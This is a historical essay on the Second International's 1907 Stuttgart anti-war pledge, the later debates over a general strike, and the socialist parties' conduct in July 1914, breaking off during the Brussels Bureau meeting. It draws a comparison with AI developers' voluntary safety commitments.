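# The Second International's 1907 anti-war pledge, its collapse in 1914, and voluntary commitments among AI developers

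## What was the Second International, and why compare it with AI developers?

The Second International was a federation of mostly European socialist and labour parties, founded in Paris in 1889. At a congress in Stuttgart in 1907, its member parties resolved to do all they could to prevent a war between their countries. They did not promise a general strike, though it is commonly believed that they did. When war came in August 1914, most of the parties in the warring countries supported their own governments, and the International broke apart.

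According to *Socialism and the Great War* (Haupt, 1972), the Second International's leaders thought they could mobilise five million organised workers for peace, and the organisation was a candidate for the Nobel Peace Prize in 1913. Security services across Europe prepared files on the people due to attend its 1914 congress.

The companies that build the most capable AI systems now make public promises of restraint too, often with no law to enforce them. This resemblance is a reason to compare the two cases. How far it goes depends a good deal on what sort of organisation the International was, and it was a surprisingly slight one.

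### A federation of national parties

Each member party had its own voters, funds and troubles with the police. The largest was the Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD). Just before the war, it had about a million members and held 110 of the 397 seats in the German parliament, the Reichstag (Mühlhausen 2015, *Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD)*).

The legal risks differed by country. Germany had an Anti-Socialist Law until 1890, and the chancellor, Bismarck, wanted to replace it with a harsher one that would have barred socialists from the Reichstag. In Austria, the authorities trained artillery on the streets of industrial towns before the first May Day demonstrations in 1890. In France, ten people died in street fighting at Fourmies on May Day 1891. These details, from *Problems of the Second International*, a chapter in a general history of the movement, help explain why no party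 wanted foreigners to choose its tactics.

For its first eleven years the International had no committee, secretariat, rules or official name. It existed only while a congress was sitting, and the socialists of each host country organised and paid for the congress.

*Stuttgart Congress, August 18–24, 1907* reproduces the rules the International had by 1907. All the parties and labour organisations of one country formed a national "section". Delegates normally voted individually, but any three nations could demand a vote by section, in which each section cast between two votes (Luxembourg) and twenty (the big nations). The number depended on paying members relative to population, "the importance of the nationality", the strength of the unions, cooperatives and socialist organisations, and the political power of the party or parties.

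A section could divide its votes among its members. Lenin's *The International Socialist Congress in Stuttgart* (1907) records that the Russians gave ten of their twenty votes to the Social Democrats, seven to the Socialist-Revolutionaries and three to the trade unions. Some of the congress's tallies include half-votes.

Small countries had real influence under this system. At Stuttgart, a commission had drafted a resolution that accepted colonial rule in principle, provided socialists ran it. The full congress rejected it by 127 votes to 108, with 10 abstentions, although most of the German delegation supported it. In a second 1907 article under the same title, Lenin credited the result to the small nations, which had no colonial policy of their own or suffered from someone else's.

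So a congress could outvote its strongest party but could not formally make it comply. Lenin wrote that the decisions were formally "not binding on the individual nations", but that because of their moral weight, parties broke them less often than they broke the decisions of their own national congresses. He gave no count, and he was writing within weeks of a congress that he thought his side had won.

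His view has some merit. The 1904 congress in Amsterdam called on the quarrelling French socialists to unite, and in 1905 they formed a single party, the SFIO, which Jean Jaurès led in practice.

In 1891 the International resolved that workers should stop work on 1 May unless conditions in their country made it impossible. According to *Problems of the Second International*, the German Social Democrats voted for the resolution but called no strike and held their demonstrations in the evening. August Bebel, the party's leader, explained in 1893 that a May Day strike would mean direct conflict with the government, and that if the party wanted such a conflict, it would prefer to choose the time itself.

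The French had plenty to gain from uniting. The Germans feared that a strike would provoke a new wave of repression. On this evidence, moral weight was enough when parties had little to lose by obeying, and an escape clause covered the other cases. In the German case, only one day's work was at stake, and the country was at peace.

### The Bureau in Brussels

The Paris congress of 1900 gave the International a permanent office, the International Socialist Bureau, to which each country sent two delegates. The Belgian members acted as its executive committee, with Émile Vandervelde as president and, from 1905, Camille Huysmans as paid secretary. The founding resolution, in *Paris Congress, September 23–27, 1900*, mostly lists clerical tasks: collecting information, circulating national reports before each congress, drawing up a code of past resolutions, publishing pamphlets and manifestos,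 and keeping an archive.

By 1907 the Bureau had some powers, nearly all over procedure. It settled appeals over who could join, divided a section's votes when the section could not agree, and ruled on which late resolutions were urgent enough for a congress to hear. The Stuttgart congress also approved an emergency procedure. As soon as events made a war "possible or probable", socialist members of parliament were to hold a special conference alongside a meeting of the Bureau to discuss common action.

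The Bureau could hold discussions, but it had no means to instruct a party, discipline its deputies or call out its supporters. Haupt writes that for years it was no more than a "letter-box" for the socialist world. Édouard Vaillant, a French leader who wanted it to do more, in 1910 called it "a linking, not a leading organ".

Only a full congress could make decisions for the whole International, and after 1900 the regular congresses met every three or four years. Haupt adds that even in the last days of July 1914, it did not occur to the Bureau to set aside this limit on its authority. If a crisis began between congresses and moved too fast for the parties to convene one, the people handling it would have no authority to settle it.

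The parties had kept the Bureau weak on purpose. They were determined to keep their autonomy, and the loose structure allowed socialists of every kind to belong to one body. A Bureau that could give the parties orders would probably have had fewer members. The First International, of the 1860s and 1870s, had tried to lead from the centre and had split, partly over that attempt.

### Parties and trade unions

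A general strike is a stoppage of work across many industries at once. Belgian socialists had used one in 1893 to win voting rights for more people, and some members of the International, mainly French, wanted to threaten one to prevent war. But a party could not organize a general strike by itself, because workers took direction from their trade unions, which had their own leaders, strike funds and views on how to spend the money.

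In Germany the two sides had been at odds for years. Carl Legien, the most prominent German union leader, told a union congress in 1899 that organised workers did not want the *Kladderadatsch*, the collapse of the existing order that revolutionaries looked forward to. Annerfelt's *Die Massenstreikdebatte 1905/06* (2020) treats the speech as an open challenge to the party.

In 1905 a union congress at Cologne opposed the political mass strike, while a party congress at Jena accepted it as a possible weapon. In a resolution adopted at Mannheim, the SPD (1906) reaffirmed the Jena decision, found that the Cologne decision did not contradict it, and declared the argument closed.

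In substance, the Mannheim deal gave union leaders an effective veto over undertakings such as general strikes. A press cable from Berlin, preserved in Papers Past as *Socialists in Congress*, reports a vote of 386 to 5 for the central bodies of the party and the unions to act together in undertakings "such as general strikes". Langerhans, in *Richtungsgewerkschaft und gewerkschaftliche Autonomie 1890-1914*, places the conflict in the context of Germany's industrialisation, arguing that the party had stood above the unions only while German industry was still backward by English standards.

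The unions also had a voice inside the International. According to the party theorist Karl Kautsky, whom Lenin quotes, they supplied about half of the German delegation at Stuttgart. The congress recognised that party and union each had its own domain, and asked only for close relations between them. Most of the French delegates opposed even that, because they held that unions and parties should be wholly independent. Party leaders in Germany and France, the two countries where a strike against a Franco-German war would have mattered most, therefore had no authority to promise one.

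### War credits and defensive war

A party could deliver its votes in parliament on its own. Parliaments had to approve war credits, which are government borrowing to pay for a war. The International took a strict line on military spending in general. The Paris congress of 1900 had declared socialist deputies "unconditionally obliged" to vote against every expenditure on armies, navies or colonial expeditions, and the Stuttgart congress repeated that they had a duty to grant no money for armaments.

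This is why the vote on war credits became the visible test of where a party stood. It took place on a known day, and each deputy voted yes, voted no or abstained. Deputies could vote without first getting a union's agreement, and socialists abroad could read the result in the newspapers. Speeches for peace were open to several interpretations, and the size of a demonstration depended on the police and the weather.

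The vote on war credits had two weaknesses as a test. First, the SPD held little more than a quarter of the seats and could not have blocked credits that the other German parties supported, so voting against them would have been symbolic and would not have reduced the army's funding. Second, the SPD's deputies voted as a bloc, so the public vote showed the party's position but not the size of its minority. According to Mühlhausen, the deputies split 78 to 14 in their private meeting in August 1914, and the next day all of them voted for the credits in the Reichstag.

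The doctrine was also inconsistent about national defence. Most socialist leaders thought a party could support a war fought to repel an attack, and the Stuttgart resolution recommended replacing standing armies with an armed people as a democratic form of national defence. But the 1900 rule against military spending had no exception for defence. In peacetime a party could hold both positions because nothing forced it to choose. Once a war began, its leaders would have to decide within days who had attacked whom, and much of what they knew would come from their own government.

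### The comparison with AI developers

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do now. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires the developer to make or keep. Many of these promises appear in a safety framework, a developer's own published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For instance, a company might promise that if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it will hold the model back until safeguards are in place.

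The 1907 pledge resembles AI developers' voluntary commitments because in both cases rivals, or members of rival nations, promise joint restraint with no higher authority to enforce it. The promise is easy to make while keeping it requires little sacrifice. When the incentives change, perhaps quickly, self-interest favors breaking the promise, and national loyalty may too. This happened to the socialist parties in the summer of 1914. AI developers could face something similar if a competitor pulled ahead, or if a government decided that their restraint was helping a foreign rival.

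The two cases also differ in ways that could make AI companies' promises to each other more or less fragile than the socialists' were. German and French socialists did not compete with each other, since a socialist who won a seat in Lyon did not take one from a socialist in Leipzig. AI companies compete for the same customers and engineers, which ought to make their promises more fragile.

On the other hand, the socialists had promised to stop governments with armies and could fail because they were too weak, whereas a developer mostly promises to control its own conduct. It can decline to release a model without anyone's help, so it has less of an excuse for breaking its promise. Governments could also turn companies' promises into law. That would address the lack of enforcement within one country, but the situation between the United States and China looks much more like Europe before 1914.

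Nobody seems to have published this comparison before, so no critics have tested it, and it deserves some suspicion. The International is a single case that attracts attention because it failed. No one can use it to estimate how likely unenforced pledges are to fail, since its collapse would look the same even if ten others from those years had held.

A single case can suggest a mechanism, a series of steps by which people who apparently meant what they promised came to do the opposite. We can then ask whether AI developers could follow the same steps. But hindsight can distort our account of those steps. Haupt complained that historians kept explaining the socialist leaders' behaviour by what happened after 4 August 1914, and blaming them for failing to see in July what became clear only later.

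## What did the parties promise at Stuttgart, and had they agreed on a general strike?

The parties had not agreed on a general strike. The word "strike" does not appear in the resolution on war that the Stuttgart congress adopted in August 1907. The resolution left socialists to use whatever means they thought most effective. The French wanted it to name the strike as one of those means, but the Germans refused. The two parties were still arguing about it in July 1914.

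The proposal dated back at least to the Brussels congress of 1891, where Ferdinand Domela Nieuwenhuis moved on behalf of the Dutch delegation that socialists in all countries should answer a declaration of war by calling on the people to strike. The Marxists Internet Archive's *Appendixes* to the congress resolutions reproduce his motion. According to Haupt, the congress rejected it as an anarchist deviation, and for the next decade and a half the International's main remedy for war was to vote against military spending.

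The Moroccan crisis of 1905–06, which set France against Germany, reopened the question. In September 1905, Jaurès and Vaillant asked the Bureau to have the parties work out in advance what they would do, separately and together, to stop a war. The Bureau agreed and put militarism on the agenda for Stuttgart. The Belgian party and Britain's Independent Labour Party backed the French. The SPD brought its own resolution instead of accepting the French position.

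### Four drafts

Bebel's draft, for the SPD, mostly restated what earlier congresses had resolved. It condemned militarism in general terms but included no concrete steps for workers to take if war threatened. The Socialist Standard's *50 Years Ago* reprints Bebel's view from 1907 that, as long as wars were possible, every nation needed a military organisation strong enough to resist an aggressor.

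Jaurès and Vaillant, speaking for the majority of the French, wanted the International to meet a threat of war with a general strike. According to Haupt, Jaurès's full list of measures ran "from intervention in parliament and agitation to the general strike and insurrection". But Riddell (2007), in *1907*, points out that Jaurès and Bebel had each pledged loyalty to his homeland in a defensive war.

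Gustave Hervé, a French anti-militarist, went much further. According to Lenin's *Militant Militarism and the Anti-Militarist Tactics of Social-Democracy* (1908), Hervé's followers held that the worker has no fatherland, so every war is fought for the capitalists. They wanted workers to answer any declaration of war, regardless of who had attacked whom, with a military strike (soldiers refusing to serve) and an insurrection. A press cable from Berlin, in Papers Past's *The Socialist Conference*, reports a "violent scene" between Hervé and Bebel, who objected that such propaganda endangered peace and that German military circles were watching it closely.

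The fourth draft came from Jules Guesde, who led the French minority. *Motion on militarism and war* (Guesde, 1907) argued that militarism was a product of capitalism and would end only when capitalism did. Guesde thought special campaigns against it distracted workers from winning political power, and that talk of desertion and revolt put recruits off. In the meantime, he wanted socialists to press for shorter military service, vote against all money for the army, the navy and the colonies, and campaign for a general arming of the people. If a conflict threatened, the Bureau should meet and "take the necessary measures", which he did not specify.

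Guesde's draft comes close to telling workers to wait for the revolution, but deputies could at least vote against military budgets without help from unions or soldiers. The promise Jaurès and Vaillant wanted depended on the unions, and Hervé's depended on conscripts who would face military punishment.

### How the subcommission merged them

The congress's commission on war could not agree, so it handed the drafts to a subcommission of thirteen, with two members from each of six large countries and Vandervelde for the small ones. No official minutes of its talks appeared, so historians rely on the text it produced and on what the participants said later.

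The subcommission started from Bebel's draft. The French contributed a long passage on what socialists had already done against war. Rosa Luxemburg then submitted amendments she had drafted with two Russian Social Democrats, Lenin and Julius Martov. Under the most important one, if socialists failed to prevent a war, they were to work for a quick end to it and use the crisis it created to hasten the fall of capitalist rule.

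Oddly, the SPD would not endorse a strike that might prevent a war, yet it accepted a sentence about using a war to bring down the social order. Haupt argues that most delegates attached little importance to the amendment because it concerned a hypothetical future and seemed to commit them to nothing for the moment. They regarded talk of revolution as a way to frighten the bourgeoisie, and few of them were planning one.

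Lenin later recalled long negotiations with Bebel over the wording of a first draft that was much more open about revolutionary agitation and action. In the Marxists Internet Archive's version of this recollection, Bebel refused the draft, saying "then the Public Prosecutor will dissolve our party organizations", and he would not risk that while nothing serious was happening. The drafters consulted lawyers and rewrote the passage several times before Bebel accepted it.

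Lenin was not a neutral witness, and the story makes him look bold and Bebel timid, but it is believable. Bebel had led his party through twelve years of the Anti-Socialist Law. During the congress, the German authorities expelled a British delegate, Harry Quelch, for calling the peace conference then meeting at The Hague a "thieves' supper". The police could read anything the SPD promised in public, and a detailed plan for stopping a mobilisation would have been good evidence in court. So some of the vagueness came from legal risk rather than reluctance.

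The full congress adopted the merged text by acclamation and without debate in order to show a united front, according to a cable in Papers Past's *The Socialist Congress*. Papers Past's *End of Socialist Congress* describes frantic cheering, the Internationale sung in four languages, and spectators throwing roses and carnations from the galleries.

Hervé wanted an assurance that the Germans agreed with the resolution, and not with what Bebel and the Bavarian leader Georg von Vollmar had said in committee. He had some reason to ask, because Vollmar had declared at Stuttgart that love for humanity "cannot prevent us from being good Germans", in a speech that Lenin quotes. The Wairarapa Age's *The Socialist Congress* (1907) reports that Vandervelde replied that the Germans agreed with the combination of resolutions, which did not answer Hervé's question.

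### The text, clause by clause

Most of the resolution analyzes why capitalist states fight, who bears the burden, and what socialists have already done. The pledge comes in two short clauses at the end, one for when war is imminent and one for when it has broken out. *Stuttgart Congress, August 18–24, 1907* has the full text. Five questions help in reading the pledge, or any other promise without an enforcer, including an AI developer's: whom does it bind, what triggers the duty, what action does it require, who checks, and what follows a breach?

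The duty falls on "the working class and its parliamentary representatives in the countries concerned". A whole class cannot sign a promise, so nobody can hold it to one. The deputies are the only identifiable people in the phrase. The two clauses do not mention party executives, newspaper editors or trade unions, and they give socialists in neutral countries no specific task.

The first duty began when war was "imminent", but nobody had the job of declaring that it was. The emergency procedure for socialist members of parliament was easier to trigger, though it only provided for a discussion. Any five parliamentary groups could invoke it once war was "possible or probable", wording that came almost unchanged from the French proposal of 1905.

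The text has no exception for a country under attack. Read literally, it gave parties on both sides of the frontier a duty to prevent a war and to end it quickly if it came. But as Riddell notes, the congress neither endorsed nor condemned the idea of a defensive war, although everyone knew that Bebel and Jaurès believed in it.

At the SPD's congress in Essen later that year, members asked whether the party's conduct in a war would depend on who had started it. Bebel said it would be sad if Social Democrats could not tell with certainty, in every case, whether a war was aggressive or defensive. Kautsky thought the distinction was out of date. According to Haupt, the International treated the matter as academic and put its effort into preventing war instead.

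Before a war, the resolution requires socialists to "do all they can" to prevent it, using the means they consider most effective. These may vary with the state of the class struggle and general political conditions. Earlier in the text, the congress explained that the International "cannot lay down rigid formulas" because the parties' circumstances differed.

The parties promised to do "all they can", but each judged for itself what would work. The promise would have been a heavy obligation for a party that had the power to strike and believed a strike would work. But a party that held some rallies, concluded that nothing more would help and stopped there had arguably kept its word.

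The clause on what to do after war breaks out also lets the parties choose their methods, but it gives them less freedom because it fixes the aim. They were to work for a speedy end to the war and use the crisis to bring down capitalist rule. It is hard to see how a party could do that while helping its government fight, though one might argue that a quick victory also ends a war. Most delegates had thought this amendment harmless, but it was the part of the pledge that a party could most plainly break.

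Nobody checked whether the parties kept their promises. The Bureau was to give "assistance". The parties did not have to report what they had done or prepared, and no other party had a right to ask.

The resolution set no penalty for breaking the pledge, and the rules the congress adopted for the International had a procedure for admitting organisations but none for expelling them. Admission began with the existing members in each country, so if the SPD had broken the pledge, the first body entitled to an opinion on whether it still belonged would have been the German section, which the SPD dominated.

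### Money for armaments and money for a war

The congress also declared it the duty of socialists, and especially of their deputies, to fight against military and naval armaments and "not to grant any money for such purposes". This was a rule about armaments, listed with other peacetime tasks such as teaching young workers the spirit of brotherhood and replacing standing armies with militias. The two closing clauses, the only ones that deal with imminent or actual war, do not mention money. The resolution therefore contained no explicit rule on whether deputies could vote for war credits once war had begun.

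There is still a good argument that a vote for war credits broke the International's policy. War credits pay for weapons, among other things, and the armaments clause has no expiry date. The resolution also reaffirmed earlier congresses' decisions against militarism, which would include the Paris rule of 1900 against all spending on armies. But this argument relies on combining several texts, and a deputy who believed his country was under attack could answer that the congress had been writing about peacetime budgets.

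One more sentence in the resolution, committing socialists to vote against war credits in any war, whoever began it, would have settled the question. But Bebel and Jaurès would have had to give up their support for national defence to accept it, and the resolution would probably not have passed unanimously.

### The strike proposal at Copenhagen

After Stuttgart the Bureau kept passing resolutions. In October 1908, during the crisis over Austria's annexation of Bosnia, it asked all the parties to redouble their vigilance and look for practical measures that might prevent a war. According to Haupt, the British delegate Bruce Glasier warned that "such obscure and meaningless resolutions can have no influence on politics". His colleagues replied that the organisational difficulties were considerable.

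The next full congress met in Copenhagen in 1910. Keir Hardie, of the Independent Labour Party, and Vaillant proposed amending the resolution on war to declare the general strike a "particularly effective" means of preventing war, especially in the industries that supplied arms, ammunition and transport. The commission rejected the amendment by 131 votes to 51, with 2 abstentions, according to the Marxists Internet Archive's *Copenhagen Congress, August 28–September 3, 1910*.

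If the amendment had passed, it would have recorded the congress's opinion that strikes were particularly effective, but each party would have remained free to choose its own means, and none would have been obliged to strike. The Germans still fought it hard, presumably because they saw that a party that had called strikes particularly effective would find it awkward, in a crisis, to explain why it was not calling one.

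Glasier sat on the commission and described the argument in his party's newspaper. In his account, *The Copenhagen Congress* (Glasier, 1910), the amendment's chief opponent was Georg Ledebour, who reported for the commission and belonged to the left of the SPD. Ledebour called the amendment right in theory but quite impracticable. An Austrian delegate said adopting it would be the death knell of his party.

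Hardie had already offered to withdraw the amendment if the Bureau circulated a paragraph recommending that parties and labour organisations "consider the advisability and feasibility" of a strike against war. The next congress would then make a decision. The French, American and South German members of the commission accepted this, but Ledebour, speaking for the Germans as a whole, at first declined.

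Hardie told the congress that he did not expect workers to strike against a war at present, and that they never would unless socialists began to educate them. He put his hopes in the miners, who could stop a war on their own by withholding supplies. Glasier writes that the Germans joined in the applause at the end.

To avoid a fight in front of the full congress, a group that included Vandervelde, Luxemburg, Victor Adler of Austria and Friedrich Ebert of the SPD proposed that the Bureau study the amendment and report to the next congress. Hardie and Vaillant agreed, and the congress approved. It then adopted the main resolution, which repeated the two Stuttgart clauses word for word. It also directed the Bureau to seek agreement on united action among the parties of the affected countries if war threatened.

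A second Copenhagen resolution, which has had less attention, slightly changes the answers to the five questions. Two Dutch delegates, Hendrick van Kol and Willem Vliegen, drafted it on the general problem of carrying out congress decisions. The congress declared that written instructions would be difficult to devise and that the national parties must have the power to choose the "manner and moment". It also insisted that the parties had a duty to do everything possible, and it told the Bureau to summarize before each congress how they had carried out past resolutions.

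The International now had a checking procedure of a kind, but it was slow. A party could learn from the report what its neighbours had done over the last few years, but not what they would do next week. The next regular congress was due to meet in Vienna in 1913, but the parties postponed it until August 1914, and it never took place.

### What became of the study

The Bureau's study of the strike made little progress. Haupt traces it through the Bureau's correspondence. Huysmans suggested that Vaillant might tone down his text, and Vaillant replied that nobody had the right to alter it while the parties were considering it. In December 1910 Huysmans sent the proposal to every affiliated party for comment, and four replied.

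In Britain, where Hardie might have hoped for support, trade unions were sent hundreds of questionnaires on the subject and answered eight. The CGT, the main French union federation, told Vaillant that it would meet any plan for war with a general strike and insurrection. By 1914, however, it accepted a general strike only if it was international.

The Bureau discussed the matter in September 1911, and the objections were practical. Bebel worried that plans might leak and expose socialists to reprisals. A French delegate from Guesde's wing pointed out that his party had no influence over the unions and could not start a general strike. Luxemburg liked the principle, but she thought that once war had broken out, railwaymen would have no chance to strike.

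In the autumn of 1912 war broke out in the Balkans, and the International called an emergency congress at Basel for 24 and 25 November to display unity. The leaders agreed on a text beforehand. Luxemburg was among those who wanted a paragraph on radical steps such as an anti-militarist general strike. The Bureau could not agree on one, and the manifesto that went to the 550 delegates named no means of action. Jaurès said it prescribed no particular course of action but did "not exclude a single one".

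The Basel manifesto was nevertheless more definite than the Stuttgart resolution. It gave tasks to particular parties, the most important being for the workers of Germany, France and Britain to do their utmost to bridge the quarrels between their governments. It also declared that no national interest could offer even a pretext for the coming war, which, taken seriously, ruled out the plea of self-defence. But Haupt shows that from 1913 many socialist leaders quietly revised this analysis, as relations between Britain and Germany improved and a general war began to seem unlikely.

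The German unions wanted the strike proposal dropped. On 11 December 1913 the SPD's executive met the unions' general committee to prepare for the Vienna congress. Hugo Haase, the party's co-chairman, hoped the subject would hardly come up. Legien told him that the party must take a firm stand against the advocates of a general strike, at home and abroad, and that those advocates could not carry out their plan without the unions anyway. At a Bureau meeting in London a few days later, Haase and Ebert tried to get the item off the agenda, but Vaillant refused to withdraw it.

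The SPD's position then seems to have softened. According to a police report on a meeting of its leaders and deputies on 28 April 1914, Hermann Molkenbuhr, of the party executive, accepted that socialists must resist a European war by every means, including the general strike and refusal to serve. But he would not agree to fixed tactics, saying "we do not wish to enter into commitments which we cannot carry out." He suggested that the International set up a "war council" at the Bureau to advise on action if a decision was needed. The police report is the only evidence for the war council proposal, and Haupt found no trace of it in the Bureau's papers, so it should be treated with some caution.

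At the end of May, Haase wrote to Vaillant rejecting both a strike by transport workers to cut off supplies and a general strike in response to war. He thought each party should stay free to choose its own means, as at Basel. But he asked why they should appear divided in Vienna when they agreed on so much, and said he would be delighted to reach an understanding before the congress met.

### The French vote of July 1914

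The SFIO held a special congress in Paris from 14 to 16 July 1914 to settle its position for Vienna. Jaurès brought a new text that described a general strike, "simultaneous and internationally organized" in all the countries involved, as the most workable way to prevent war and make governments submit their dispute to arbitration. The congress adopted it by 1,690 votes to 1,174, about 59 per cent of the votes cast.

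Jaurès had changed the proposal to meet the Germans' objections. In Haupt's account, the strike would now come before a declaration of war, because Jaurès agreed that socialists could do nothing more once war was declared. Its aim was limited to arbitration, which the Germans also wanted. The strike also had to be simultaneous, which Jaurès explained in his newspaper, *L'Humanité*, would improve the chances of peace and keep "the most generous nations" from acting alone and weakening their own defences.

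This came close to a conditional commitment, a promise to act only if named others do the same. French workers would strike if German workers did. But it was not quite a promise, because the congress had voted on which means was best, and the SFIO could not commit the unions to a strike. The vote also settled only what the French would argue for in Vienna, and the International itself had decided nothing.

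Guesde was not persuaded. He argued that even if the Bureau managed to start the strike everywhere at once, it would be most effective where socialism was strongest and workers were best organised, and that country would lose the war. He called this "high treason against socialism". The Germans had long made the same argument, with their own country in mind as the best organised.

Jaurès replied that the strike would come before the fighting. But if the strike failed to stop the war, the country with the most disciplined unions would begin the fighting with the most disrupted railways and factories. Starting together would protect a party from striking alone, but it would not make the strikes equally disruptive, and Jaurès does not seem to have had an answer to this part of Guesde's objection.

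On 14 July, as the French congress opened, Victor Adler wrote to Kautsky that the Hardie-Vaillant amendment was "less acceptable than ever" to the Austrians and would have to be reworded. The July crisis came before the Vienna congress could meet. Haupt thinks the congress might have accepted Jaurès's version, but that the German union leaders would then have publicly rejected the decision and nobody could have enforced it.

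### Did the vague wording empty the pledge?

Socialist leaders at the time gave conflicting accounts of what they had promised at Stuttgart. Lenin hailed the resolution as a victory for revolutionary Marxism, the SPD's leaders thought they had defeated Hervé, and Jaurès announced a decisive success for the French policy. Haupt calls the resolution a "blunt conceptual instrument" that prolonged the split it was meant to heal, as Hervé had suspected before the delegates left the hall.

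The Stuttgart resolution can be defended on the grounds that no stronger promise was available. Vandervelde warned there that a resolution committing the French to a strike while the Germans refused one would put the congress in an impossible position. The lopsided vote at Copenhagen suggests that he had judged the Germans and their allies correctly. If the congress had insisted on a strike, it might have lost its largest party, the SPD, or exposed it to prosecution. The SPD might also have failed to carry out a strike clause it had signed under pressure, just as it voted for a May Day strike in 1891 and then did not hold it.

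Unity also helped the parties organise mass protests. On 20 October 1912 more than 250,000 people demonstrated against war in Berlin alone, and in November over 100,000 gathered just outside Paris, where speakers from other countries' parties joined the French. The parties organised these protests under the loose wording agreed at Stuttgart, which let each use the means it preferred. Nobody can show that the crowds kept the great powers out of the Balkan war, and Haupt thinks they gave the International an illusion of power. But the movement could hardly have assembled them if it had split over the strike in 1907.

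On balance, the defence is right about 1907, because the Germans had never made a stronger pledge that the wording could have weakened. W. E. Walling, an early American historian of the International, called the resolution a careful compromise designed to cover up differences, and also "a correct reflection of the consensus of socialist opinion". Both descriptions seem accurate.

The parties' conduct over the next seven years is harder to defend. A vague agreement can be a reasonable first step if the people who made it then work out the details. The parties had a specific proposal to study, an office to collect their answers and, from 1910, an instruction to report back, but only four replied. Bebel's fear of prosecution explains why the SPD could not publish a plan, but not why it tried to keep the subject off the agenda.

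The loose wording also misled the people who had agreed to it. At Basel, Vaillant told the delegates that the International had not rejected the general strike and insurrection, or the determination to use them as a last resort. He was confident that every section would do its duty. Haupt writes that he "mistook his wishes for facts". Because the manifesto ruled nothing out, Vaillant could sincerely believe that the Germans had privately accepted measures they would not sign, while a German leader could just as sincerely believe that he had made no such commitment.

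## What did the socialist parties do between 23 July and early August 1914?

For about a week after Austria's ultimatum to Serbia on 23 July, the socialist parties published manifestos, held mass meetings and arranged a congress, as they had in earlier crises. Between 31 July and 4 August, the German and French parties came round to supporting their governments, and both voted for war credits on 4 August. The Belgian party, most of the British Labour Party and the Austrian party's newspaper also backed the war. The socialists in the Serbian and Russian parliaments did not, nor did the Italian party or Britain's Independent Labour Party.

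### From the ultimatum to the call for a meeting

An assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austrian throne, in Sarajevo on 28 June. The next day the SPD's executive discussed whether the International's congress could still meet in Vienna in August and asked the Bureau to consider the matter. Friedrich Adler, the secretary of the Austrian party and Victor Adler's son, replied that the Germans had nothing to worry about.

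By the middle of July the leaders were going on holiday. *The Second International 1889-1914* (Joll, 1956) reports that Kautsky left for Rome, Ebert for the island of Rügen, Victor Adler for a German spa, and Philipp Scheidemann, another member of the SPD's executive, for the Alps. Vandervelde was in England. Jaurès rarely took holidays and stayed in Paris until 24 July, when he left to speak in a by-election near Lyon.

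Friedrich Adler changed his mind about holding the International's congress in Austria on 21 July, after the Austrian censor cut every reference to the Hardie-Vaillant strike proposal from his party newspaper's report on the French congress. The party's executive was away, so he needed until 23 July to gather enough colleagues for a meeting. Three hours before Austria delivered its ultimatum, they agreed to move the congress abroad, though most refused to believe that war was possible.

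On 24 July Huysmans telegraphed the Bureau's Belgian executive from Brussels, "War expected. Must I convoke Bureau." One member advised waiting a day for better news. Vandervelde agreed to a meeting if Victor Adler did. On 25 July Huysmans also asked Jaurès, Vaillant, Adler and Molkenbuhr, and Jaurès answered that afternoon, "Urgently convene Bureau." Adler thought a meeting almost inevitable, because someone had to approve the congress's change of venue, but he too wanted to wait a day. On the morning of 26 July Huysmans summoned the Bureau to meet on the 29th.

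This was quick work for an office with one paid secretary, but in their letters that week Huysmans and his correspondents mentioned only two reasons to meet: to decide what to do about the congress and to hear a report from the Austrians. Vaillant, who had spent years pressing for a strike against war, wrote on 26 July that the Serbian and Austrian parties, "above all the Austrians", should decide what to do.

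### Manifestos and mass meetings

The SPD reacted more sharply than the other parties. On 25 July its executive published an appeal that condemned Austria's demands as a deliberate provocation. It called on the German government to restrain its ally and, if that failed, to stay out of the war. The executive warned that a general war was close and asked members to hold mass meetings, but it did not mention strikes. *The Socialist Party in the Reichstag and the Declaration of War* (La Chesnais, 1915) gives the appeal in English.

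On the same day, the party's main newspaper, *Vorwärts*, went further and claimed that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had "unquestionably" promised to stand behind Austria (quoted in Bevan, *German Social Democracy During the War*, 1919). The claim was correct, although the paper had no documents to prove it.

Members held 27 meetings in Berlin on 28 July, and Bevan lists demonstrations in more than twenty other German towns between the 26th and the 30th. Some of the Berlin crowd marched down Unter den Linden, where they met patriotic counter-demonstrators and the police. Estimates of the number of marchers range from ten thousand to a hundred thousand.

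The government had decided to tolerate the meetings. On 26 July it summoned Haase to the Prussian Ministry of the Interior to tell him what speakers could and could not say. He went with Otto Braun, the party's treasurer, and according to Joll, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg was there too. Bethmann Hollweg told them that Germany would stand by Austria. Haase answered that his party regarded the alliance as purely defensive, and that a war Austria had started with Serbia would not be defensive.

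In France the party's leaders thought the German and Austrian socialists should act first, since their governments were causing the trouble. On 27 July Jaurès drafted a manifesto warning of catastrophe, but he also expressed confidence that the French government was working for peace. Only the CGT sounded as it had before the crisis. On 26 July its newspaper said that workers must answer any declaration of war with a revolutionary general strike.

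The leaders of the French and German unions were in Brussels that week for a Belgian union congress. Léon Jouhaux of the CGT spoke briefly with Legien there, on 25 July according to Bevan and on the 27th by most other accounts. In Joll's version they talked for five minutes without a common language. Jouhaux asked what the German unions would do, and said that the French would call a general strike if the Germans did the same. Legien "remained prudently silent". In another version he said that in a war, "We shall defend ourselves." This was an informal exchange between two union officials, and Legien had opposed general strikes for years, but some French writers later treated it as the moment when German socialism refused to cooperate.

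### The Brussels meeting

About thirty delegates met on the morning of 29 July, the day after Austria declared war on Serbia. They included Jaurès, Vaillant, Guesde, Haase, Kautsky, Luxemburg, Hardie, Glasier and both Adlers. The Serbian delegate could not reach the meeting. Huysmans's office took minutes in French, which have since been found, although Joll thought that nobody had kept a record. The minutes are hasty and incomplete, so the private notes of the Swiss delegate, Robert Grimm, and a report by the Spanish delegate, Antonio Fabra-Ribas, are useful for checking them.

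Victor Adler spoke first, and his report dismayed the others. He said that demonstrations had become impossible in Austria, that war with Serbia was popular, and that ideas of striking were "mere fantasies". He argued that resistance would destroy thirty years' work without any political result. "We want to save the party," he told them. He still hoped the war would stay local. The Czech delegate, Antonín Němec, agreed that his party could do nothing.

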